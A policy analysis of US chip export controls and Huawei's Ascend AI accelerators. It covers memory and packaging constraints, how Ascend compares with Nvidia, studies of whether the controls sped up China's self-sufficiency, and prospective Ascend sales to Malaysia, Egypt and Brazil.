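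Epoch estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would make about a million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's expected output of nearly 100 million. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China supplied would raise Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's, but that would mean more than $40 billion worth of memory in a year, which Epoch considers implausible. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with much faster growth in Chinese memory production, Huawei makes 12–18 million H100 equivalents, still far fewer than Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

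### Packaging, where China is strongest

Packaging joins the processor dies and memory into one device. Foreign chip companies have sent this work to Asia for decades, so the Chinese packaging firms JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have plenty of experience. Packaging can also improve a device without finer circuitry, because a package can hold more dies. Epoch describes Huawei's plans for the next two years as largely a packaging roadmap, since SMIC's next process will add only about 20% to transistor density.

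Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch use packaging as their main example of design-around in the first paper of the CSIS series. They argue that export controls have sped up China's efforts to avoid American technology, and that advanced packaging could let it leapfrog the United States and its allies. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation funded this paper too. Both sell packaging tools, and some of Applied Materials' are under export control, so they have a direct interest in the argument that controls backfire.

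Huawei's most ambitious plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack one layer of processor circuits on top of another. Two layers can hold up to twice as many transistors as one in the same area, and signals can travel a short distance vertically instead of crossing the chip. Huawei reports that folding part of its 2026 Kirin phone chip raised density by 54% and cut power use by 41%.

An accelerator is much harder to fold than a phone chip. It produces far more heat, and its larger dies are more likely to have defects. A stack works only if both of its dies do. In Epoch's example, about half the stacks of two phone dies would work, compared with roughly 1% of stacks of two 800-square-millimetre dies. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid some of this waste. Huawei doesn't plan to fold an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to start stacking much denser circuits.

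LogicFolding still needs foreign tools. Export controls don't cover the bonding machines, which come mainly from EV Group in Austria and Besi in the Netherlands. Epoch AI reports that Chinese customers accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and for 45% in the last quarter. Naura introduced a Chinese bonding machine in March 2026, so this dependence may not last. Stacking three or more layers will be harder, partly because it needs tools that the United States does control.

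### Ascend against Nvidia

Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. Nvidia's H100, which is four years older, has a TPP of about 16,000, and its current B300 has about 54,000. The gap is smaller in memory speed, where the 950DT is about as fast as an H100 and half as fast as a B300. If the 950DT costs around $20,000, as Epoch guesses, it offers the same memory speed per dollar as a B300 but less than a third of the computing power per dollar.

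Nvidia also makes more chips, about 5.9 million this year compared with Huawei's 1.5 million. Epoch puts Huawei's total computing output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at no more than 6% at the top of its uncertainty range. If Downing is right and none of the Chinese HBM materialised, the share would fall only to about 3.3%. A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) analysis put the share at 4% for 2026, assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips, and at 2% for 2027.

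The percentage can fall while Huawei improves quickly, because Nvidia improves too. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues find in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a company four years behind has chips about a seventh as fast, which is close to the present gap between the 950 and the B300.

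Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September Huawei moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by nine months and admitted that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. A week later, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, knew of the new schedule but still expected Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. In summarizing Epoch's work, they describe supply as part of the problem, so an earlier launch wouldn't help much if Huawei couldn't get enough memory.

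Huawei is doing much better in its home market. In 2024 it made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while Nvidia legally delivered around a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Huawei's Eric Xu was claiming that Ascend outsold Nvidia in China, though Huawei concedes that data on Nvidia's share is hard to collect. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly all of the market. Market share is a poor measure of quality here, because Nvidia can't freely sell its best chips in China.

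### Thousands of weaker chips

Huawei also tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Training a large model means dividing the work among many chips, which constantly exchange results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack so that each can communicate with any other at full speed. Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links up to 8,192 chips. On paper, 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 950s can do as many 4-bit operations per second as about 1,200 of Nvidia's B300s, or 17 racks.

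Huawei arranges its chips in levels because connecting thousands of them to one another at full speed would be too expensive. Each rack holds 64 chips, each pod has 16 racks (1,024 chips), and the full system has eight pods. Neighbouring chips have fast links, but data for a distant chip passes through shared connections that may be congested. The system therefore works best on jobs that software can divide so that most data moves between neighbouring chips.

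Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement. Each is divided into many sub-networks, or "experts", and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute, and the messages between chips are small. Huawei hasn't published the network measurements that outsiders would need to check how well this works at full scale.

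Clustering Ascend chips works around the limits of SMIC's factories, but it uses more electricity and more memory, which is scarce. A customer needs nearly seven Ascend 950s to match the computing power of one B300. Each Ascend chip draws hundreds of watts and needs cooling and its own memory. The optical links between racks use still more power, and they break down more often than the short copper cables inside an Nvidia rack.

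### Programming the chips

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, a set of software tools that Nvidia and its customers have been improving for nearly twenty years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018. Epoch considers CANN years behind, so Huawei's Ascend chips probably achieve a smaller share of their theoretical speed than Nvidia's chips do.

Huawei is trying to make switching from Nvidia easier. Its Ascend 950 can organise work the way CUDA programs expect, which earlier Ascend chips couldn't, and Huawei has released much of its CANN software as open source. The software should also improve with use. Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, so they have good reason to find out what slows Ascend chips down and tell Huawei. But Epoch finds that they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

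### Which models were trained on Chinese chips?

Running a finished model is much easier than training one. A model can answer a user's question on a few chips, and if a chip fails, another can take over. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks or months, and a fault in a few of them can interrupt the whole run.

There is good evidence that leading Chinese models run on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that highly capable open models in China now run on Ascend and Cambricon chips, and that companies have begun to train some models on domestic chips. The evidence on training is much weaker, partly because outsiders can download an open model and test whether it runs on an Ascend chip, but usually have to rely on a lab's own account of which chips it used for training.

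Huawei has trained its own Pangu models on Ascend chips, so the chips can be used for training. A leading lab with access to both Ascend and Nvidia chips is a better test, and the clearest such attempt failed. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but according to Epoch they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. That was in 2025, before the Ascend 950 was in production, so a lab trying today might do better.

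## Did the controls cause China's substitution, or only speed it up?

Some critics of the controls think that they defeat themselves, because cutting China off from American technology gives Chinese suppliers the customers they need to catch up. ASML's finance chief used a version of this argument against the MATCH Act. It has four steps:

1. The controls stop American firms from selling to Chinese customers.
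2. Those customers buy from Chinese suppliers instead.
3. The suppliers use the money and experience to improve.
4. Eventually China no longer depends on American technology, and the controls have nothing left to deny.

Any of these steps could fail. A customer might buy a Japanese machine instead of a Chinese one, or a Chinese supplier might earn a lot from older tools and never learn to make advanced ones. Even if all four steps hold, the controls are responsible only for progress that China wouldn't have made without them.

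### What China planned before 2018

China was trying to replace foreign chip technology long before the current period of chip controls began in April 2018, when the United States restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. A 2006 national science plan, cited in CSIS's 2024 study of toolmakers, called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2015 roadmap set targets for particular tools. It called for Chinese firms to supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm chips by 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20–14 nm chips by 2025. Also in 2015, the state's chip fund, known as the Big Fund, invested in the toolmaker AMEC.

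CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes the fullest case that the controls backfired. It puts public funding for China's chip campaign, which began in 2014, at about $150 billion, including money spent since the controls. China aimed to make 70% of the chips it uses by the end of 2025 and reached about 30%.

In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2026) measured dependence across many technologies by comparing how often Chinese and American patents cite each other. They found that China's dependence on American technology peaked around 2009, about nine years before the ZTE case.

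China has also caught up in industries without controls, so selling to China doesn't guarantee that it will stay dependent on foreign suppliers. The United States never restricted exports of equipment for making silicon solar cells, and Chinese firms now dominate the markets for both the cells and the equipment. Tesla's Shanghai factory gets more than 95% of its parts locally, and the suppliers it helped to develop now also sell to its Chinese competitors. Chip tools are much harder to make, however, so China might not have mastered them as quickly under open trade.

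The controls probably did change what Chinese customers wanted. For decades, Beijing had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips and tools, but they had mostly preferred foreign ones, which were better. In 2019, the memory-chip maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on it. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time; it was reacting to the risk of a future ban.

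### Have American firms lost sales?

Trade figures don't clearly show that the controls reduced American exports to China. In *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues matched controlled products to detailed customs codes and compared American exports to China with exports to other countries between 2017 and 2021. They found no evidence that the controls had reduced exports to China. CSIS figures, which include an estimate for 2024, show that the three big American chip toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. The likely reason is that Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before the next round of controls.

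Individual American companies lost customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or one of two smaller lists. It compared them with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, over the three years before and after a listing.

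The affected suppliers dropped the listed customers, as the law intended, but they also ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that weren't on the lists and started 60–68% fewer new ones. They may have feared that these customers would pass goods on to a listed firm or be listed by BIS next. The suppliers didn't replace the lost Chinese customers with new ones at home or in allied countries. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to similar firms, while their capital spending didn't change significantly.

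Investors reacted as soon as BIS announced a listing. The average supplier's shares lost 2.5% within 20 days, after adjusting for market movements. That is $857 million per supplier, or roughly $130 billion for all 156. This widely quoted total is lost market value, not lost sales.

These results are compatible with the trade figures, because a supplier can lose a listed customer while total Chinese demand grows and other factories stockpile. Patent filings suggest a similar retreat by American firms. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent applications in China fell by 12–40% in restricted fields relative to other fields, while applications from Chinese and other foreign applicants did not fall significantly.

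### Who gets the orders instead?

Crosignani and colleagues also followed the listed Chinese firms, which replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones and ended up with about as many suppliers as before. But the study counts supplier relationships, not the value of purchases, so a new Chinese supplier of simple parts counts as much as a lost American supplier of etching machines.

Tool sales are a better guide to how much business has moved to Chinese suppliers. CSIS estimates that Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023, while another estimate puts it at 15%. CSIS's localisation paper says their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, with 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. Most of these tools were probably for making older chips.

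Some of that rise may reflect the end of stockpiling. Suppose Chinese factories buy $45 billion of foreign tools and $5 billion of domestic ones in one year, then cut their foreign purchases to $20 billion. The domestic share doubles from 10% to 20% without any extra domestic sales. Chinese toolmakers' revenue has grown quickly, so the end of stockpiling can't explain the whole rise, but it makes market share a poor measure of how much the controls helped them.

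The Chinese government also steers orders directly. In 2024 it reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

### Nvidia chips that Beijing discouraged

Beijing has discouraged companies from buying American chips even when Washington has allowed the sales, so American controls are not all that keeps Nvidia out of China. In the summer of 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip designed to meet earlier American limits, and Chinese officials soon urged companies to avoid it. The Trump administration later approved exports of the much faster H200 and of AMD's MI308. CSIS's localisation paper reports that Beijing encouraged firms not to buy American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was planning to cap imports of advanced AI chips.

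Beijing therefore provides some of Chinese chipmakers' protection, which would remain if the United States lifted its controls. This suggests that the controls didn't cause all of the substitution. But Beijing's policy may be a lasting effect of the controls, since a government that has lost its supply once has good reason not to rely on the same supplier again. The CSIS paper quotes a similar argument, that escaping the American "chokehold" matters more than any temporary gain.

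A government that had always wanted to protect its chipmakers would also have discouraged these purchases, so the episode can't show which motive mattered more. Either way, relaxing the controls now would probably help Nvidia less than it would have in 2022.

### Do Chinese suppliers learn more?

Economists have mostly measured learning by counting patents. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one of the best-designed studies, uses an older American rule. In 2006 BIS drafted tighter controls on 77 types of product that might help China's military. After a review it dropped 18, and the final 2007 rule covered the other 59. The study uses data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 with firms that had imported only from the 18.

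Other studies compare firms on the Entity List with similar unlisted firms. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), examines the patents of 182 listed firms. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines the finances of 149 listed firms between 2012 and 2024.

| Chinese firms | Study | Effect relative to similar firms |
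|---|---|---|
| Importers of products controlled in 2007 | Liu and colleagues | R&D spending up 49.1%, patent applications up 41.3% |
| Domestic suppliers of those products | Liu and colleagues | Patent applications in the controlled technologies up 361% |
| Firms on the Entity List | Cao and colleagues | Patent applications down 9.9%, or 14.0% when adjusted for quality |
| Firms on the Entity List | Albertson and colleagues | Revenue down 58%, total assets down 36%, employment down 33% |

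The 361% increase is small in absolute terms because suppliers started from only about 0.02 applications a year each. It adds about 0.07 applications per supplier per year, or roughly 90 a year across the 1,321 suppliers in the sample. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax records, which may have favoured firms that did well after 2007. When the researchers match firms more closely on past performance, the importers' rise in R&D spending is no longer statistically significant, although the rise in patents remains significant.

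The declines among listed firms also need careful interpretation. Cao and colleagues found that the whole decline in patents came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. They judged quality from patents filed at the American, European and international offices, which are a small part of Chinese innovation. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) reports that only about 1% of the patents in China's national records also have an American filing. Albertson and colleagues could include only firms that kept reporting for at least three years after listing, so they may have missed some that failed. They also cite four recent papers that find more innovation after a listing, in contrast to Cao and colleagues' results.

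In most of these studies, a listing hurts the listed firm but slightly helps the firms that supply it with technology. Cao and colleagues found that patents rose modestly in fields that supply technology to sanctioned fields, and Han and colleagues found that firms in these supplier fields became more productive and did more original research. This supports the third step of the backfire argument, which depends on suppliers. But in AI chips, some of the suppliers that most need to improve are themselves on the Entity List, including SMIC and the design-software firm Empyrean.

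None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 controls, and patents are an imperfect sign of whether a factory can use the resulting machine. The evidence is consistent with the controls moderately speeding up substitution that was already under way, probably more in tools for older chips than in tools for advanced ones. Nobody has measured by how many years the controls brought forward or delayed China's substitution.

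### ITIF's model of a complete break

Some critics add that American firms will fall behind because they have less money for research. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, a 2025 report from a Washington think tank, is a common source for this claim. It models what would happen if American firms lost all their chip sales in China.

China bought $151.3 billion worth of chips in 2024, and American firms supplied 50.7% of them, so losing all those sales would cost the firms about $77 billion a year. They spent 17.7% of their revenue on R&D. ITIF calculates that if they kept that percentage the same, they would spend about $14 billion less, a fall of 24%. It also assumes that jobs would fall in proportion to revenue, which gives a loss of more than 80,000 jobs in the industry.

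ITIF then divides the lost sales among other countries' firms according to their current market shares for each type of chip. South Korean firms gain about $21 billion and Chinese firms only $9 billion, or 12% of the total. After five years, Chinese firms have 7.5% of the world market instead of 6.3%. In this model, competitors in friendly countries gain most of the sales that American firms lose.

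None of this has happened, and the actual controls cover a limited range of chips. The R&D loss in the model is a fixed percentage of an assumed fall in sales, but companies might protect their research budgets or sell more to data centres elsewhere. ITIF considers its estimate cautious because it expects companies to cut R&D by more than their revenue falls. They might, but the New York Fed study found that American suppliers cut jobs without significantly cutting capital spending, so firms don't cut everything in proportion. ITIF's mildest scenario is probably closer to current policy. In it, American firms lose 10% of their Chinese revenue and R&D falls by a little over $1 billion.

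ITIF also assumes that the United States doesn't use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign firms are free to take over the sales that American firms lose. If Washington did use the rule, South Korean and Taiwanese firms couldn't sell many of the chips that ITIF expects them to sell.

### Blocking the substitutes too

A ban on American goods and a ban on foreign substitutes can affect Chinese suppliers very differently, though people on both sides often treat them as one policy.

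Suppose a Chinese factory spends $100 million a year on etching machines: $50 million on American ones, $40 million on Japanese ones and $10 million on Chinese ones. If the United States bans only the American machines and the factory divides its spending as ITIF assumes, the Japanese supplier's sales rise to $80 million and the Chinese supplier's to $20 million. If Japan's machines also become unavailable, the Chinese supplier could get the whole $100 million, provided its machines are good enough.

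Some buyers appear to have turned to other foreign suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American firms already selling to listed Chinese customers earned more after the listings, especially if they were based in countries allied with the United States. One example they give is ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese firms until the Dutch government restricted those sales. But importers affected by the 2007 rule found it hard to switch, and their purchases of controlled goods from all foreign countries combined fell by 55.4%. BIS had considered foreign availability when choosing the products, so they may have been unusually hard to find elsewhere.

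According to the market-research firm TrendForce, Chinese chipmakers could still buy some tools from other foreign suppliers in mid-2026, because American toolmakers generally faced stricter limits than Dutch and Japanese ones. When Washington extends its foreign direct product rule or persuades allies to match its controls, it blocks more of these purchases. Buying Chinese tools then becomes the main legal option, apart from using older equipment or doing without.

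The controls give Chinese toolmakers more customers, but they can also make their tools harder to build. Before October 2022, toolmakers could generally buy American components and hire American experts. R&D spending by the eight largest listed toolmakers was growing very quickly before the controls, and growth slowed somewhat after 2021. CSIS suggests that the early controls increased Chinese demand for local tools without cutting off the foreign help toolmakers relied on, and that later controls cut off much of that help. But it says the data can't establish this, and stockpiling of foreign machines could also explain the slowdown.

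If CSIS is right, partial controls may be the most likely to backfire. *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the American economy, using a trade model in which a partial cut to China's semiconductor productivity lowers American real income, while a complete cut raises it. The model covers income, not security, and no real set of controls denies China everything.

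### Is a delay worth it?

Defenders of the controls can accept that these measures give China more reason to become independent, but they reply that the years before it succeeds are valuable. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* quotes Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, as saying in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. AEI argues that denying China EUV machines has already left its AI labs without enough computing power to serve their models to users worldwide. It says the mistake was letting China keep buying the older DUV machines.

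Suppose that without controls China would have become independent of foreign chips in 2040, and that the controls bring this forward to 2034. Critics would count six lost years of American leverage. Defenders would count the twelve years from 2022 to 2034 in which Chinese labs had fewer chips. They could add that leverage is of little use if the United States never exercises it, although it might have been worth saving for a war or another crisis.

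The two sides disagree about how much sooner China will become independent and how much an American lead is worth in the meantime. A comparison like the one for the 2007 rule would help answer the first question. Researchers could compare controlled and uncontrolled tools of similar technical difficulty to see whether Chinese suppliers gained ground faster in the controlled group after 2022. The comparison would need to cover tools working on advanced production lines, since sales for older chips are weak evidence about AI. CSIS's comparison of whole market segments in 2024 found that technical difficulty predicted Chinese progress better than the strictness of controls did. This supports the controls' defenders, but the study was too broad and too early to settle the matter.

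To judge what the lead is worth, researchers would need to know what Chinese labs would have done with more chips. The defenders' case would be strong if the shortage delayed the labs' strongest models by years or kept them from running those models for many users, but much weaker if the labs made up for most of the shortage with more efficient methods, smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

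## Are governments outside China turning to Chinese AI chips?

Nvidia's losses inside China don't show whether anyone would choose a Chinese accelerator freely, since both governments restrict what Chinese companies can buy. Sales abroad are a better test, and so far there are almost none to examine. When Huawei bid for an Egyptian contract in August 2026, it had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal, according to Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. The cases people cite most often are at different stages, and none of them is known to have an Ascend chip running yet:

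| Where | What Huawei would supply | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Ascend 910Cs for a national AI project | Government leaning towards Huawei in September 2026, nothing signed |
| Egypt | 2,008 Ascends for government data centres | Huawei has bid; no winner as of early September 2026 |
| Brazil | A computing centre in Rio de Janeiro | Announced in August 2026, due to start in July 2027 |
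| Huawei's own cloud in Latin America | Ascends that customers would use through the cloud | Under study in June 2026, no timeline |

### Malaysia

Malaysia is seriously evaluating Huawei hardware for a 2-billion-ringgit ($494 million) project meant to give it more control over national data, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and the prime minister's office and the digital ministry didn't reply to its questions. The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project (Telecompaper, *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*). It was unclear how many chips Malaysia would buy (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*).

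A Malaysian order would be for the Ascend 910C, because Huawei is still making the newer 950 in limited numbers. This year's 910Cs depend on foreign memory, so the order would show foreign demand for a Chinese design but give little evidence of whether China can supply the world from its own factories.

American chips have become harder for Malaysia to buy since Bloomberg's report, because BIS's November rule requires a licence for accelerators going there. The rule could push the government towards Huawei or make it more careful about annoying BIS, which grants the licences.

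### Egypt

Huawei's bid in Egypt offers 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training models and another 600, either 950s or older 910Bs, for running them. Huawei and the Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek would build the centres within 12 months. The whole order would do the work of roughly 300 of Nvidia's B300s.

Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) relays Bloomberg's description of the bid documents, which describe a system that recognises vehicles and people and links them to a national population database. Some of the sample video applications carry the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security. Egypt would be buying software and services as well as chips, so a win for Huawei wouldn't necessarily mean that Egypt preferred its chips.

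The State Department responded by asking Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to form a consortium and make a rival offer. None had confirmed taking part by late August. Washington also has some leverage because AI chips have needed an American licence for export to Egypt since 2023, though it isn't clear whether officials have raised this with Cairo.

President Xi Jinping visited Cairo at the start of September and left without a concrete AI agreement. On 9 September Egypt announced a data centre that would use Nvidia technology. AFP's *Egypt moves to build $1 bn AI data centre with Nvidia tech* (2026) reports that Vodafone Business, Elsewedy Electric and Nvidia's main partner in Africa, Cassava Technologies, will start with 20 megawatts for $200 million and hope to reach 200 megawatts for $1 billion.

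Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, treats this as an American victory. The article appeared on Alhurra, a broadcaster the US government has long funded, and its conclusion seems premature. Huawei bid to build data centres for the government, while the Nvidia project is a commercial venture that expects foreign investment, so Egypt could easily go ahead with both. Alhurra reports elsewhere that Egypt hasn't disclosed the value of Huawei's offer, whether a rival American bid exists, or when it will decide.

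### Brazil and Huawei's Latin American cloud

Brazil has made the firmest public commitment. On 20 August it announced about 2.3 billion reais ($444 million) of AI spending, according to Ayres of Reuters. 1.3 billion reais will go to a supercomputing project in Rio de Janeiro with Huawei and iFlytek. About 1 billion more will buy a supercomputer through a tender that officials expect Nvidia to win. It should be working by the end of 2027.

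It's less clear what Brazil has agreed to buy from Huawei. Ayres doesn't name the processors, though they are presumably Ascends. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) describes the 1.3 billion reais as covering chip development as well as advanced computing, so the machine may cost less. The money comes from a public fund that pays in phases, so a later government could slow either project down.

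Brazil originally planned one supercomputer, but its science minister said the government rewrote its AI plan to get two, one American and one Chinese, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil to order two supercomputers, one from each superpower*. Brazil therefore still plans to use American technology alongside the Chinese machine. Having both also costs more. Brazil will need two sets of software and two groups of trained engineers, and it won't be able to pool the machines for one large job, according to The Next Web's *Brazil is building two AI supercomputers, one Chinese and one American* (2026).

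Huawei may also bring Ascend chips to Latin America without selling them. Mark Chen, who heads its Latin American cloud business, told Patrick (2026) in June that the company was studying whether to run the chips in its own cloud there (*Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Customers could then try the chips without buying a data centre, and Huawei would keep control of scarce hardware. Chen gave no date and said the Ascend 950 was still in the early stages of deployment in China.

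### Is it illegal to use an Ascend chip?

In May 2025 BIS announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon replaced that statement with a milder warning about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascends. A University of Technology Sydney commentary written that same week (UTS, 2025) called the measure a sweeping ban that applied globally. Alhurra more recently wrote that using some Ascends could break the rules "under certain circumstances", which is closer to the revised wording.

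The legal theory rests on SMIC's use of American machines to make Ascend chips, which can bring the chips under American jurisdiction through the foreign direct product rule. SMIC would then need a licence to supply them to Huawei, and BIS presumably never granted one. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item under American jurisdiction if they know that someone broke the export rules in supplying it. A Malaysian operator that had exported nothing could therefore commit a violation by running the chips if it knew they had been supplied without a required licence.

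BIS has to presume how a particular chip was made, and a buyer might dispute the presumption. The buyer would have a harder time claiming ignorance, since BIS has published its warning. Teter's objections to the versions of the foreign direct product rule aimed at named companies also apply here.

Stan reports that the American warning singled out the 910C, the chip Malaysia is considering. The same reasoning would apply to the 950s in the Egyptian bid unless SMIC can make them without American machines, and there is no sign that it can. A government that buys Ascends to avoid American export law might therefore get chips that Washington still considers subject to it. Thales Alenia had a similar problem with its "ITAR-free" satellites.

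BIS doesn't appear to have penalised anyone for using an Ascend chip. That is weak evidence of how it would treat a foreign buyer, because hardly anyone outside China has had the chance to use one, and BIS has little power to investigate companies inside China. Fining a foreign government would be awkward, but BIS could refuse that government's licences for Nvidia chips or put a company such as Telekom Malaysia on the Entity List.

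### What do the buyers say they want?

Brazil's government has been the most explicit, stating that its strategy is "not to depend on a single company, technology or country". That applies equally to the United States and China. The Next Web reads it as worry about losing American supplies, noting that Washington has repeatedly changed which Nvidia chips can be exported to which countries. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes Brazil as wary of relying too much on China and swapping one dependency for another.

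The Malaysian government regards its choice as purely commercial, according to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources. A government about to ignore an American warning would have good reason to call its choice commercial whatever its motives. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has also said that Malaysia doesn't want to be only a consumer of foreign technology, though buying finished accelerators from Huawei wouldn't by itself make it more than that.

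All three governments mention control over national data, but this doesn't explain why they would choose Huawei, since a local data centre offers the same benefit with Nvidia's chips. Developing Telecoms reports that Egypt's communications minister made the same claim for the Nvidia-based centre, because it would store and process data inside the country. The legal risks differ somewhat. According to theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, the American CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad, while Chinese companies must assist their country's intelligence services.

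Price is the motive with the least evidence. No buyer has published Huawei's price. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) claims that Huawei's offer to Egypt is probably cheaper than an American one, but this is a guess. theCUBE Research considers financing decisive for Egypt, which has more than $165 billion of external debt and has lost much of its Suez Canal income. If that's right, a Chinese loan on easy terms could matter more than the price or speed of the chips.

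Diplomacy probably matters too. Fortune (2026) reports that Egypt sees its ties with China as a way to diversify its partnerships, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that neither Cairo nor Beijing wants an exclusive relationship. A Huawei bid can be useful to Egypt even if Huawei loses. Egypt had been one of many countries waiting for American licences, but within weeks of the bid the State Department was trying to put together an offer for it.

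### Few chips to spare

Huawei's largest obstacle abroad may be supply. In 2025 it approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia with only a couple of thousand processors, and offered its second-best model because it couldn't make enough 910Cs. Supply has improved since then. The Egyptian order would take only about 0.13% of the accelerators that Epoch expects Huawei to make this year, so the company can fill a few orders for publicity.

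Large exports would be much harder, because Chinese customers want the same chips. Alibaba and ByteDance have bought the 950PR, and Huawei has admitted that it can't meet demand. The shortage affects even Huawei's own building programme. *O grande centro de IA da Huawei visto por satélite* (Mainenti, 2026) describes a huge Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that is still one-fourteenth the size of the world's largest, in a country with plenty of electricity but too few chips.

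A foreign buyer would also have to adapt its programs to Huawei's weaker software, and would find fewer local engineers who know it. A data centre needs support for years after it opens. An expert quoted by Alhurra warned that tighter American restrictions could interrupt deliveries of chips or software updates to Egypt even after the centre was running.

### The Gulf states took Nvidia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had dealt with Chinese technology companies for years before they agreed to American terms for Nvidia chips. Lee counts dozens of agreements since 2018, but many were for surveillance or smart-city projects. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture with the facial-recognition company SenseTime.

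President Trump toured the Gulf to sign chip deals in the same month that BIS issued its Ascend warning. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales to G42, a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi, and to HUMAIN, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements. Each company's limit is more than a hundred times the computing power Huawei offered Egypt.

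Adeli reports that in July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies, which made it easier for G42 to get Nvidia and AMD chips. Four months later, Washington imposed a new licence requirement on Malaysia. It now seems to negotiate access country by country, which gives governments reason to maintain good relations with it, but also to worry that the terms will change.

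These deals suggest that governments choose American chips when they can get them in quantity. They don't show that the Gulf states would have turned down a comparable Chinese offer, because Huawei was never able to make one. American chips aren't always on offer either. Stan notes that a US programme for promoting AI exports had produced no deals by late August.

### Does Europe want to escape American rules?

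The European Union's €30 billion plan for AI "gigafactories", which The Next Web mentions for comparison with Brazil, is far larger than any of the Huawei projects. The gigafactories are computing centres and won't make chips. They could reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies, but their builders will still have to buy accelerators, most likely from Nvidia. If they do buy from Nvidia, the centres will depend on American suppliers and export law.

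Spain has a partnership with Brazil to develop chips based on RISC-V, an open instruction set that Chinese designers also use. Brazil presents the partnership as part of its effort to spread its dependence across more suppliers. Using an open instruction set wouldn't free the chips from the foreign direct product rule. The rule reaches chips through the American design software and factory machines used to make them, and neither this partnership nor the gigafactories would replace those tools.

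## What can governments see of who trains frontier models?

When a foreign company buys accelerators from Nvidia, at least one American firm knows about it, and BIS often does too. If the company bought from Huawei instead, as Malaysia is considering, the US government might have to rely on news reports and satellite images. The United States could therefore lose information as well as sales if a separate Chinese supply chain developed.

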